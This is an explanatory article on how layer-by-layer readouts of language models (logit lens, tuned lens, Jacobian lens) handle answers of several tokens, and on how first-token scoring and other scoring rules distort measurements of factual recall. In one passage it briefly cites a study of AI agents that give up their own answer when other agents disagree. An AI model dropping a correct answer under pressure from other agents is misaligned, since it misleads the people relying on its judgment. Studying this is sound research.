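# Multi-token answers and tokenization errors in layer-by-layer readouts of factual recall

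## How a layer is read as tokens, and how answers are split

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, or a single character. Given the prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in", a model that has learned the fact will usually go on to produce "New York City". The model processes the prompt through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here, and each layer revises the model's internal state. To find where in the stack a recalled fact first appears, researchers often convert the state at each layer into a ranking of the tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for the answer in that ranking. However, an answer is often longer than one token, and "New York City" is three tokens long.

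### Tokens

A tokenizer is the program that splits a model's input text into tokens. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other model families use byte pair encoding. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from data compression because translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not generate a word outside it. Of 100 rare words they sampled from German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. They stored frequent words whole and built rare ones from pieces.

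The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of adjacent symbols in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats. The toy text in Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, a guide to a widely used software library, contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The pair u+g occurs 20 times, so "ug" is the first new symbol. The pair u+n is next, with 16 occurrences. The following two merges are h+ug, with 15, and p+un, with 12. "Hug" and "pun" are then single tokens, while the rarer "pug" is still split into "p" and "ug". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, made up of 256 byte values, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker.

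Sennrich and colleagues left out pairs that cross a word boundary, and tokenizers that first split text at spaces have the same limit. With this limit, a three-word answer takes at least three tokens, no matter how famous the place is.

Whether a tokenizer splits a word depends largely on how common the word is. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compares current tokenizers on the 10,000 most common English words and finds that the number of words per token falls as the words become rarer. The effect is much stronger for names. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 of the names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. A tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". An increase of one standard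 deviation in log frequency multiplied a name's odds of being a single token by 2.94, while an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied them by 0.51. With frequency and length held fixed, the odds for names held mostly by men were 3.36 times those for names held mostly by women. A researcher who avoids split answers by keeping only one-token names therefore gets a sample skewed towards common, short and male names.

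Spaces and capitals complicate matters further, because most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. The documentation that Hugging Face provides for GPT-2's tokenizer has an example. "Hello world" becomes the tokens numbered 15496 and 995, and the same text with a space in front becomes 18435 and 995. The word "Hello" has two entries in the vocabulary, and the model learns a separate vector for each. Capital letters multiply the entries again. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, count up to six forms of one word: lower case, title case and upper case, each with and without the space. They looked at the 10,000 most frequent English words in cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer, and found that the 3,784 words it stores whole have on average 4.2 forms each. Two forms of a word need not even split the same way. For 5,178 words in cl100k, one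 form is a single token and the other breaks into two or more pieces, as when "together" is whole after a space and "to" plus "gether" without one. (The convention is not universal. Land and Meister build on reverse-engineering work which suggests that Anthropic's Claude models mark word boundaries and capitals with separate codes.)

A search of a ranking therefore finds the wrong entry if it leaves out a token's leading space or adds one that doesn't belong. The token that should follow "located in" is " New", with a leading space, and a search for "New" without the space would look up a different row. Models also sometimes produce one form where the other belongs. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "February", where the swap leaves the printed text unchanged once software has tidied the spaces.

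### Hidden states and the output matrix

The model begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Each layer adds something to it. If h_l is the vector on entering layer l, then

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where F_l is whatever layer l contributes, including information that the layer's attention mechanism brings in from earlier positions in the text. The vector held at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page from a course on interpretability, pictures the hidden states as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. If the tokenizer keeps every word of "The Statue of Liberty is located in" whole, the prompt has seven tokens, and in GPT-2 XL the 48 layers produce 336 hidden states for it.

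After the last layer, the model rescales, or normalises, the vector. One common method divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the output matrix W_U, also called the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a row with the vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

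Training pushes these probabilities towards the next token, so the column that starts as token i should end as a prediction of token i+1. The column over " in" therefore starts as a representation of the word "in" and ends as a prediction of what comes after it. Researchers read this column when they look for the answer.

### Three ways to read a layer

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the simplest readout in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's last step early. Take the hidden state h at some intermediate layer and treat it as though it were the final one:

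logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h))

In the layer equation, the final state equals h plus everything that the remaining layers add, and the logit lens sets that remainder to zero. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so neighbouring layers tend to keep the same coordinates, and the method worked rather well on GPT-2. Legible output was not guaranteed, because if a network used different coordinates at every layer, the output matrix would return noise until the very end. The Northeastern course shows the top token for "Miles Davis plays the" moving from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". The lens also ranks word fragments, as one of nostalgebraist's own examples shows. After "an aut", in a sentence about GPT-3, intermediate layers ranked "oreceptor" first, and the model's final prediction was "oregressive".

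On other models it did much worse. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT the top token was often just the input token again, in more than half of the layers. Even where the output looked sensible it was skewed: in one GPT-Neo model the logit lens gave some tokens systematically more probability than the final layer did, by about 4 to 5 bits of divergence at most layers. Belrose and colleagues trace the trouble partly to drift, since the statistical shape of the hidden states changes from layer to layer and the output matrix fits only the last one. Their tuned lens inserts a correction:

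tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l · h + b_l))

Each layer l has its own affine map, made up of a matrix A_l and a vector b_l. With the model frozen, training adjusts these maps to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's own final prediction over a large sample of ordinary text. The corrected readout had much less bias than the uncorrected one and predicted the next token better at every depth.

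Training towards the final prediction has a price, which a third group pointed out. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They object that the tuned lens learns a correlation. If a hidden state holds only an intermediate step, and that step usually leads to a certain answer, the trained map can jump to the answer and pass over the step. They wanted a readout based on what a hidden state causes the model to output. The J-lens multiplies the state by a matrix of derivatives:

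J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l · h))

A Jacobian records how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another changes slightly. Here it records how a small change to the hidden state at layer l affects the final-layer state at the same position and at every later position. Derivatives from a single prompt would reflect both the model's general tendencies and the peculiarities of that prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average them over positions and 1,000 prompts. The average, J_l, is one square matrix for each layer. If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the two coincide exactly at the last layer.

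In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the copied sentence. The lens returned mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and the next token of "crookedly" in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found the logit lens useful in practice, though less reliable in early layers, and they rated the tuned lens below both the J-lens and the logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps. But the tuned lens has an advantage for estimating what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, because its makers trained it for that.

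All three formulas end in the same output matrix, and so all three return a ranking of single tokens, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also observes of them. (Later work extends the J-lens to phrases, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) for example.)

### One prompt, layer by layer

The Statue of Liberty prompt comes from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which used the tuned lens to follow factual answers through four models. Suppose a researcher reads the column over " in" in GPT-2 XL. At each of the 48 layers, the readout gives a probability for each of 50,257 tokens. The researcher ranks the tokens by probability, with rank 1 the most probable. The ranks in the following table are invented, but they follow the usual pattern. From early to late layers, the top-ranked tokens are first very frequent words, then plausible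 places, then the answer.

| Layer | Token at rank 1 | Rank of " New" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | " the" | 2,140 |
| 18 | " the" | 310 |
| 26 | " Paris" | 9 |
| 30 | " America" | 14 |
| 36 | " New" | 1 |
| 48 | " New" | 1 |

The onset layer is the earliest layer at which a chosen token reaches a chosen rank. In this table, the onset of " New" is layer 26 if the threshold is the top 10 and layer 36 if it is rank 1, so an onset layer is hard to interpret without its threshold. It also depends on the readout, since a tuned lens may bring a token to the top at a different depth from a logit lens. A token can also cross the threshold more than once. " New" enters the top 10 at layer 26, drops out by layer 30 and then returns. Gupta and colleagues use the first crossing as their main measure, reasoning that it marks the least computation the model needed, and they report that the last crossing gives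 similar results.

The name "New York City" can't appear in the table because the output matrix has separate rows for " New", " York" and " City", but no row for the three together. Looking for " York" at the same position wouldn't help with the logit lens or the tuned lens, since a high rank for " York" after "located in" would mean that the model was about to output York as the statue's location. If the model predicts the right answer with near certainty, it should give " York" a low probability here and a high one at the next position. The J-lens average also includes effects on later positions, so " York" and " City" might well climb its ranking early. However, the J-lens still returns a list of separate tokens in order of strength, and nothing in the list marks " York" as the word that comes after " New".

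To read the second token, a researcher has to extend the text. One way is to append the token the model generates and read the layers at the new last position. But if the model generates " Manhattan", there is no longer a position where " York" should come next. The alternative is teacher forcing, which appends the earlier tokens of the correct answer regardless of what the model would have generated. The researcher appends " New" and reads the layers at that position for " York", then appends " York" and reads the layers there for " City". This gives each token of the answer its own rank and onset layer.

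Teacher forcing also changes the task, since predicting " York" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in New" is much easier than producing the whole answer unaided. Counts from Gupta and colleagues, who kept only cases in which the model's prediction was correct, give an idea of the difference. For two-token answers in GPT-2 XL, 285 prompts remained at the first token and 2,190 at the second. The study almost certainly used teacher forcing, because the model could hardly have predicted the second token correctly nearly eight times as often as the first unless it had been given the correct first token in the other cases.

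Many studies use first-token scoring, which counts an answer as found at a layer when its first token ranks highly there, whatever would follow. For the statue, they look for " New" in the column over " in". If it is in the top 10 (or at rank 1, or in the top 100), they record that the model has retrieved "New York City" by that layer, even though " New" could also begin "New Delhi". Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no extra text and only one lookup per layer.

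Some researchers use looser versions. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines AI agents that give up their own answer when other agents disagree, and uses the logit lens and the J-lens to check whether the entity behind the original answer is still present in the hidden state. It looks up the first token of each content word in the entity's name and keeps the best rank among them. For "New York City", " York" would count as well as " New". An entity counts as present if its best rank is within the top 100, which is the top 0.04 to 0.08 per cent of the models' vocabularies. *Silent Dissent* then subtracts the hit rate for an unrelated control entity, to correct for tokens that rank highly whatever the question.

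## What a first-token score measures

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. Let q be the prompt, and let the answer a consist of the tokens a_1, a_2, …, a_n. The probability that the model writes those tokens after q is a product with one factor per token:

P(a | q) = P(a_1 | q) · P(a_2 | q, a_1) · … · P(a_n | q, a_1, …, a_(n−1))

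First-token scoring keeps only the first factor. The result is close to the full product when the other factors are all close to 1, but you can't tell from the first factor whether they are.

### A sum over every continuation

Imagine a list of every complete text c that the model could write after the prompt, each with its probability. The probability of the token a_1 is a sum over part of that list:

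P(a_1 | q) = Σ P(c | q), over all texts c that begin with a_1

Every text that begins with the whole answer also begins with its first token, so the answer can't be more probable than its first token. The first factor is therefore an upper bound on the whole product, as Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) also note in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*.

An invented example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Somebody asks a model which university a certain Ana Ruiz attended. The model gives " University" a probability of 0.60 and " Harvard" 0.25, and various other tokens share the remaining 0.15. After " University" the token " of" is practically certain, so its factor is 1. Then comes " Michigan" with 0.30 or " Chicago" with 0.20, and many other places share the remaining 0.50 in small portions. The full probabilities are:

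- University of Michigan: 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18
- University of Chicago: 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12
- Harvard: 0.25

Suppose Ruiz went to the University of Chicago. The first token of that answer, " University", ranks first, so first-token scoring puts "University of Chicago" in first place with a score of 0.60. But the model is about twice as likely to answer "Harvard" as "University of Chicago". If Ruiz had gone to the University of Michigan, the same ranking would have counted as recall of Michigan.

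Ordinary text generation can go wrong in the same way. A model that always picks the most likely next token would write "University of Michigan" here and miss Harvard, the most likely complete answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this as one reason not to judge what a model knows from a single generated answer. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) scores the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES, which the model's tokenizer splits into three and two tokens respectively. It reports rare cases in which the most likely first token belongs to one label but the other label is more likely as a whole.

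The problem is clearer with facts about universities. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked the model OLMo-3-7B where 91 people had studied, and its top token was "University" for 54 of them. The usual setup would count that token as correct for anyone whose university's name begins with it. Rohweder and colleagues object that producing a common prefix is poor evidence that the model knows the fact. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026), which tracks a model's confidence in its answer through a chain of reasoning, also excludes cases with shared prefixes. It discards any chain in which a different interim answer begins with the same token as the final one (about 9 per cent on average).

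A low first-token probability does count against an answer, because the full answer can't be more probable than its first token. If " University" had a probability of only 0.02, "University of Chicago" could have at most 0.02. A low rank doesn't support the same inference. " Harvard" ranks second among tokens, but "Harvard" ranks first among complete answers. If the tokens above it split their probability among enough answers, a token at rank 10 could begin the most likely answer. A study that records only whether a token made the top 10 therefore loses the bound that the probability provided.

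How much of the answer a first-token score misses depends on the model and the question. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly and edited the step that turns the hidden state into a token. One such edit restored the first token of the reference answer in 82.7 to 92.5 per cent of the failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5 to 38.0 per cent. These figures come from an artificial edit applied to questions the models had already failed, so they don't estimate how often a correct first token leads to a wrong answer in normal use.

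The product of the probabilities of " New" and " York" is the probability of text that starts with "New York", which includes "New York City". To score "New York" as a complete answer, a researcher also has to multiply by the probability that the answer stops there. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) addresses the same problem with numbers. Where a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the study counts "2" only if an end marker follows, because otherwise the score for "2" would include the probability of "20".

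The upper bound also holds only for one way of splitting the answer into tokens. A model could write " Chicago" as " Chic" and "ago", and this would not count toward the probability of the token " Chicago". Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, point out that any string has exponentially many splits and that its true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum exactly is #P-hard, so it is impractical for long strings. Researchers therefore score only the split that the tokenizer produces. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that string probabilities computed this way can add up to less than 1.

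Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling and found that ignoring the other splits changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5 per cent in most cases. The gap was larger for data with long, complex words, so the error is probably larger for rare names than for common ones like "Chicago".

### One answer, several spellings

A first-token score can also understate the probability that the model names the right answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the right answer is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model gives " MIT" a probability of 0.28, "MIT" without the leading space 0.05, and " Massachusetts" 0.12. Of that 0.12, 0.10 leads to the institute's full name and 0.02 to "Massachusetts College of Art". The model will therefore name the right institution with probability 0.28 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.43. A researcher who takes the full name from a database and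 looks up only its first token, " Massachusetts", records 0.12.

A short calculation puts both errors together. Let t be the token that the researcher looks up. Its probability includes wrong answers that begin with t and leaves out right answers that begin with something else:

P(t | q) − P(any right answer | q) = P(wrong answers beginning with t | q) − P(right answers beginning otherwise | q)

For the institute this is 0.12 − 0.43 = 0.02 − 0.33. A first-token score is therefore an upper bound for one string, but it can be too high or too low for the fact that the string expresses. The two errors can also cancel, so that the score is about right even though both errors are present.

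The second error takes its name from *Surface Form Competition* by Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021). The valid wordings of an answer share a limited amount of probability, so each one reduces what is left for the others. They report that GPT-3, asked for the most populous nation in North America, scores "USA" above "Canada", but scores "Canada" higher when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A.". The ranking changes because the new wording is rare, not because the model favors a different country.

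Holtzman and colleagues tested the explanation on a dataset of causes and effects. The usual task gives the model "The bar closed because" and compares the probabilities of possible endings. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although both are good explanations. They then reversed the sentences, giving the model each explanation first and always scoring the same words, "the bar closed". Those words had a log-probability of about −12 after either explanation. Because the reversed task scores only one string, different wordings no longer compete for probability. The method requires sentences that still make sense when reversed, which rules out most questions about facts.

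*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings can't change which option ranks first when the total probability of all strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and all strings outside the list share 0.15, the runner-up would reach only 0.45 even if every one of those strings were another wording of it. The same reasoning applies to a first-token ranking at the model's output if the researcher knows what follows each token.

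Differences in spacing and capitals are easy to handle, since a researcher can look up every form of the token and add the probabilities. Aliases require a list of accepted names, and each extra first token on the list also begins some wrong answers. A longer list therefore leaves out fewer correct answers but may count more wrong ones.

A chat model may write other words before the answer. If it replies "The answer is Harvard", the first token after the prompt is " The". *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the text that instruction-tuned models wrote on multiple-choice questions, and found large mismatches between them. *The First Token Knows* (2026) skips leading punctuation, spaces and literal prefixes such as "Answer" until it reaches the first token with content. This works for text the model has already written, but in a layer-by-layer study the researcher usually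 has to choose the token position in advance.

### No probability for the whole answer at an intermediate layer

At the model's output, we can multiply the probabilities of an answer's successive tokens because they all describe one process, in which the model chooses a token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. A readout of layer l gives a distribution P_l over the next token only. *DeLTa* (2025), which uses the trend of the logits across layers to improve a model's answers, calls this distribution hypothetical. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions not to use a certain word, interprets it as the probability the model would give a token if it had to decode at that layer. For targets of several tokens, the study uses the first token.

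Take the statue prompt and layer 20. The hidden state over " in" gives a probability for " New". It gives none for " York" after " New", because " New" is not yet part of the text. Teacher forcing gives a reading for each token at its own position, and the product of the three readings is

P_20(" New" | prompt) · P_20(" York" | prompt, " New") · P_20(" City" | prompt, " New York")

The product of the three token probabilities is the probability that a model that stopped at layer 20 for every token, and used the readout as its output, would write "New York City". But the three probabilities come from three different hidden states, and the model had already read part of the answer when it computed the second and third. The product is therefore not the probability that layer 20 assigned to "New York City" when the model had read only the prompt.

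At least two kinds of model could produce readings of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.80. In one, the state over " in" already identifies the city, and later layers only have to turn it into words. In the other, that state leans slightly towards " New", and the model settles on " York" only after " New" is in the text. The product is 0.0072 for both, though only the first had recalled the city by layer 20. Gupta and colleagues describe the later tokens of an answer as easier to predict once the first is given, which agrees with the shallower onset layers they measured for those tokens.

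Taking all three tokens from the single ranking over " in" doesn't help. " New" and " York" compete for one place in the softmax, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Multiplying them gives the chance of getting " New" and then " York" in two independent draws from the same distribution, but a model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Adding the tokens' vectors loses their order. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. A J-lens ranking doesn't record the order either.

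So the upper bound applies at an intermediate layer only if the researcher means the cut-down model. A first-token score there covers only that token. Rohweder and colleagues make a related point about the last layer, where the hidden state is used to produce the next token and may hold no information about later ones. It may also hold a good deal, but a readout with one row per token can't distinguish these cases.

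### Scoring the whole answer

At the model's output a researcher can do better than the first token, and has several rules to choose from. The most direct is the teacher-forced log-probability, which is the logarithm of the product at the start of this section:

log P(a | q) = Σ log P(a_i | q, a_1, …, a_(i−1)), summed over i = 1, …, n

*JET* (2026) scores a finite set of candidate answers from such probabilities. It normalizes over the full vocabulary at every step and uses no sampling, so the score depends on the answer's text and not on an arbitrary option label. For Ana Ruiz, the rule ranks the answers correctly, with Harvard at 0.25, Michigan at 0.18 and Chicago at 0.12. It can distinguish answers that share a first token, but it has to read each candidate separately. It doesn't add together the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

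Critics often complain that the rule favours short answers. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that raw log-likelihoods may often select the shortest option. For example, *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) compares the answers "moves", which is one token, and "stays still", which is three. Favouring the short answer is reasonable if the researcher wants to know what the model will write, because that answer really is likelier, but length shouldn't matter if the researcher wants to know which option the model treats as true.

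Length normalisation divides by the number of tokens:

(1/n) · log P(a | q)

Exponentiating the mean log-probability per token gives the geometric mean of the factors. This length normalisation removes the automatic penalty for long answers, but it favours answers whose later tokens are easy to predict. "University of Chicago" has the factors 0.60, 1 and 0.20, and the factor of 1 for " of" raises its geometric mean to 0.49. "Harvard" stays at 0.25. In this example, length normalisation again ranks "University of Chicago" above "Harvard", the error that the full product had removed.

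The effect also occurs in real data. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared two-token singular verbs with one-token plural verbs, and after the early stages of training the singular always had the higher mean, so the correction was too strong. The number of tokens also depends on the tokenizer, so some evaluations divide by the number of characters or bytes instead. However, *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, finds little difference between tokens and characters when the answers are long or similar in length. Dividing by characters wouldn't fix the present example, since "University of Chicago" has three times as many as "Harvard".

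Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for wordings that are common or rare whatever the question. It subtracts the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt q_0, such as "Answer:":

log P(a | q) − log P(a | q_0)

Holtzman and colleagues use a neutral prompt suited to the task, because an answer's probability without any context varied wildly. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, their version was the best rule or tied for best on 62.5 to 87 per cent of the multiple-choice datasets. It reduces the penalty for unusual wording, but it measures how much the question raised an answer's probability, so an unlikely answer can still score highly. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, add that only unnormalised scores are the model's true probabilities, and that a score based on PMI can exceed 1.

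The following table applies these rules to Ana Ruiz. The PMI scores use neutral-prompt probabilities of 0.06 for Michigan, 0.02 for Chicago and 0.10 for Harvard, and are shown as ratios of probabilities instead of differences of their logarithms. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | University of Michigan | University of Chicago | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
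| Full probability | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Mean per token | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| PMI, as a ratio | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Harvard scores highest under the full probability, Michigan under the mean and Chicago under PMI. The rules also disagree on real options. *Consistency Without Alignment* scored its options by the raw sum, the mean per token and PMI, and reports that the rules agreed on the chosen option in only 58.0 and 63.4 per cent of cases. The choice of rule can also affect comparisons between models. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two plausible setups and got rankings that largely reversed each other (a rank correlation of −0.6). Their setups also differed in the question format and the measure of success, so the reversal can't be attributed to normalisation alone.

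Any of these scores can serve to choose among a fixed list C of candidates. With the full probability, an answer's share of the list is

P(a | q) / Σ P(c | q), summed over all c in C

The share excludes probability on anything outside the researcher's list of answers, which is useful when a model spreads its probability over greetings and filler. But it also depends on which other answers are on the list. If they are Michigan and Harvard, Chicago's share is 0.12 / 0.55, or 0.22. If the only other answer is Yale, with a probability of 0.01, Chicago's share is 0.92, although the model is no more likely to output "Chicago". Qiu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the leftover probability in a category called "other".

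Making the list is difficult. Gekhman and colleagues measure how often a right answer outscores a wrong one, and they say the list should include plausible wrong answers and several wordings of the right one, such as "NYC" and "New York City". They collected candidates by sampling 1,000 answers to each question. For 64 per cent of the questions, on average, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so they had to add it.

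Matching generated text avoids the list. The researcher lets the model answer N times and counts:

P(a | q) ≈ (number of generated answers that match a) / N

Sampling N complete answers to each question measures what the model writes, however it splits the text into tokens. Qiu and colleagues say this takes too much computation to be practical at scale. It also measures rare answers poorly. An answer with a probability of 0.0001 has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples.

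The researcher also has to define what counts as a match. *The First Token Knows* converts answers to lower case and strips articles, punctuation and extra spaces before comparing them, so "M.I.T." matches "MIT" but not the institute's full name. For paraphrases and answers that are more or less specific than the reference, Gekhman and colleagues recommend using a second language model to compare the answer with a list of accepted ones. The result then also depends on the second model's accuracy.

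Qiu and colleagues propose an approximation that takes less computation. They use the first token's probability as the score if, under teacher forcing, every later token of the answer is the model's top prediction, and zero otherwise. In the example, "University of Chicago" scores zero because " Michigan" is the likelier continuation. "University of Michigan" passes and scores 0.60, more than three times its true probability. When accepted answers share a first token, as "red car" and "red bus" do, the method merges them and requires only one of them to pass. The approximation is good when the rest of an answer is almost certain given its first token, and Qiu and colleagues train their edited models towards that.

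## How often answers share a first token, and how studies score them

### Scoring practice since 2022

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, and later studies of factual recall have reused the method and the paper's data. Causal tracing is a form of patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. The researcher first runs the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". A second run adds noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so the model usually stops predicting the answer, "Seattle". A third run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state from the first. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state helps to produce the answer. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the answer's probability in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points,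 and restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points.

The probability here is that of "emitting" the answer, and Meng and colleagues define the model as a function from a text to a distribution over the next token. That definition is enough for a one-token answer, but for a longer one it leaves unclear whether the probability is that of the first token or of the whole name.

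In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call the token a model predicts the "attribute", even when it is only the start of a name, such as "Wash" for "Washington". For each of two models, they kept about 1,200 questions that the model answered correctly from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues. When they blocked the last position of the prompt from attending to the subject in a band of layers, the probability of the predicted token fell by up to 60 per cent. This is good evidence that the model needs the subject to produce "Wash", but it can't show whether the model has already selected "Washington" or only some name that begins with "Wash".

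In the same study, Geva and colleagues also measured what a model has gathered about a subject. They took the 50 top-ranked tokens at the subject's last position and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words and word fragments from the paragraphs. The token "Wash" therefore can't count as an attribute in this measure, although it can in the blocking experiment.

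Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a simple formula could stand in for the layers between the subject and the answer. Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o the final-layer state from which the model predicts the start of the answer. Their linear relational embedding, or LRE, is the approximation

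o ≈ β·W·s + b

Each relation, such as "plays the instrument", has its own matrix W and constant vector b, estimated from eight example facts. W contains averaged derivatives, like the matrix in the J-lens. W alone underestimates how much o changes, and the number β compensates for this.

Hernandez and colleagues test an LRE in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE and the full model rank the same token first. To measure causality, they use the inverse of the LRE's weight matrix W to alter the subject representation s so that the model should give a different answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, and count how often it does. Both tests use only the first token of the answer, a limitation they discuss in an appendix. An edit meant to replace one "University of ..." with another could therefore count as a success even if the answer stayed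 the same.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) list both of these 2023 studies among the many that judge correctness by the first predicted token, a practice they call problematic. When they asked the model BLOOM in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, it answered South America (南美洲) instead of Antarctica (南极洲). The two names begin with the same token, so first-token scoring would have marked the answer correct. Wang and colleagues therefore compare full answers. In their layer-by-layer analysis, however, they track the rank of the correct answer with the logit lens, which can rank only single tokens.

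*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) shows the same combination more clearly. They asked two chat models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept a response only if all three answers exactly matched entries in a database. "Mission: Impossible" counts as wrong if the database has "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Llama-3-8B-Instruct passed on 1,235 of 8,790 actors. But they read the logit of each answer's first token to see what happens inside the model, so "Shape" stands for "Shape of You".

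Yan and Jia's main finding is that the model promotes all three answers at every step and then suppresses the ones it has already given. One of their sample responses lists *The Devil Wears Prada* and then *The Iron Lady* for Meryl Streep. Both titles start with the token "The", so at the second step a single logit can't show both the suppression of the first film and the promotion of the second. Yan and Jia also found that attention promoted the answers more visibly for cities than for songs or films. This may be partly because the first token of a city's name usually identifies the city better than "The" identifies a film.

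Studies thus began to use whole answers to select cases, but they still measure single tokens inside the model. The 2026 studies in the last two rows of the table also measure single tokens.

| Study | Cases | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 1,000 factual statements | Probability of "emitting" the answer, defined for a next token |
| Geva and colleagues | Questions with a correct predicted token, fragments included | Probability of that token |
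| Hernandez and colleagues | Facts the model predicts correctly | First token |
| Wang and colleagues | Facts scored on the full answer | Logit-lens rank of the answer |
| Yan and Jia | Responses with three exact matches | Logit of each first token |
| Rohweder and colleagues | All facts in a relation | First token |
| Scalena and colleagues | Chains of reasoning without first-token collisions | Probability of the top next token |

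### Shared first tokens in the LRE dataset

Hernandez and colleagues tested their approximation on 47 relations, with more than 10,000 facts. Rohweder and colleagues later audited this dataset and calculated each relation's collapse rate, which is the fraction of its distinct answers that share a first token with another answer. The rate exceeds 25 per cent in 6 of the 47 relations. It is highest for a person's mother (61 per cent), a person's father (58 per cent) and the university a person attended (45 per cent). Of the 69 universities, 29 begin with "University". The 45 per cent rate corresponds to 31 universities, so two others probably share a different first token.

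The collapse rate doesn't show whether many answers share one first token or small groups of answers each share a different one. For example, a relation might have 100 answers, each correct for one person, and a collapse rate of 60 per cent. If the 60 answers that share a first token all begin with the same one, a program that always outputs that token gets 60 of the 100 first tokens right. If they instead form 30 pairs, each with its own first token, a program that always outputs the same token gets at most 2 right.

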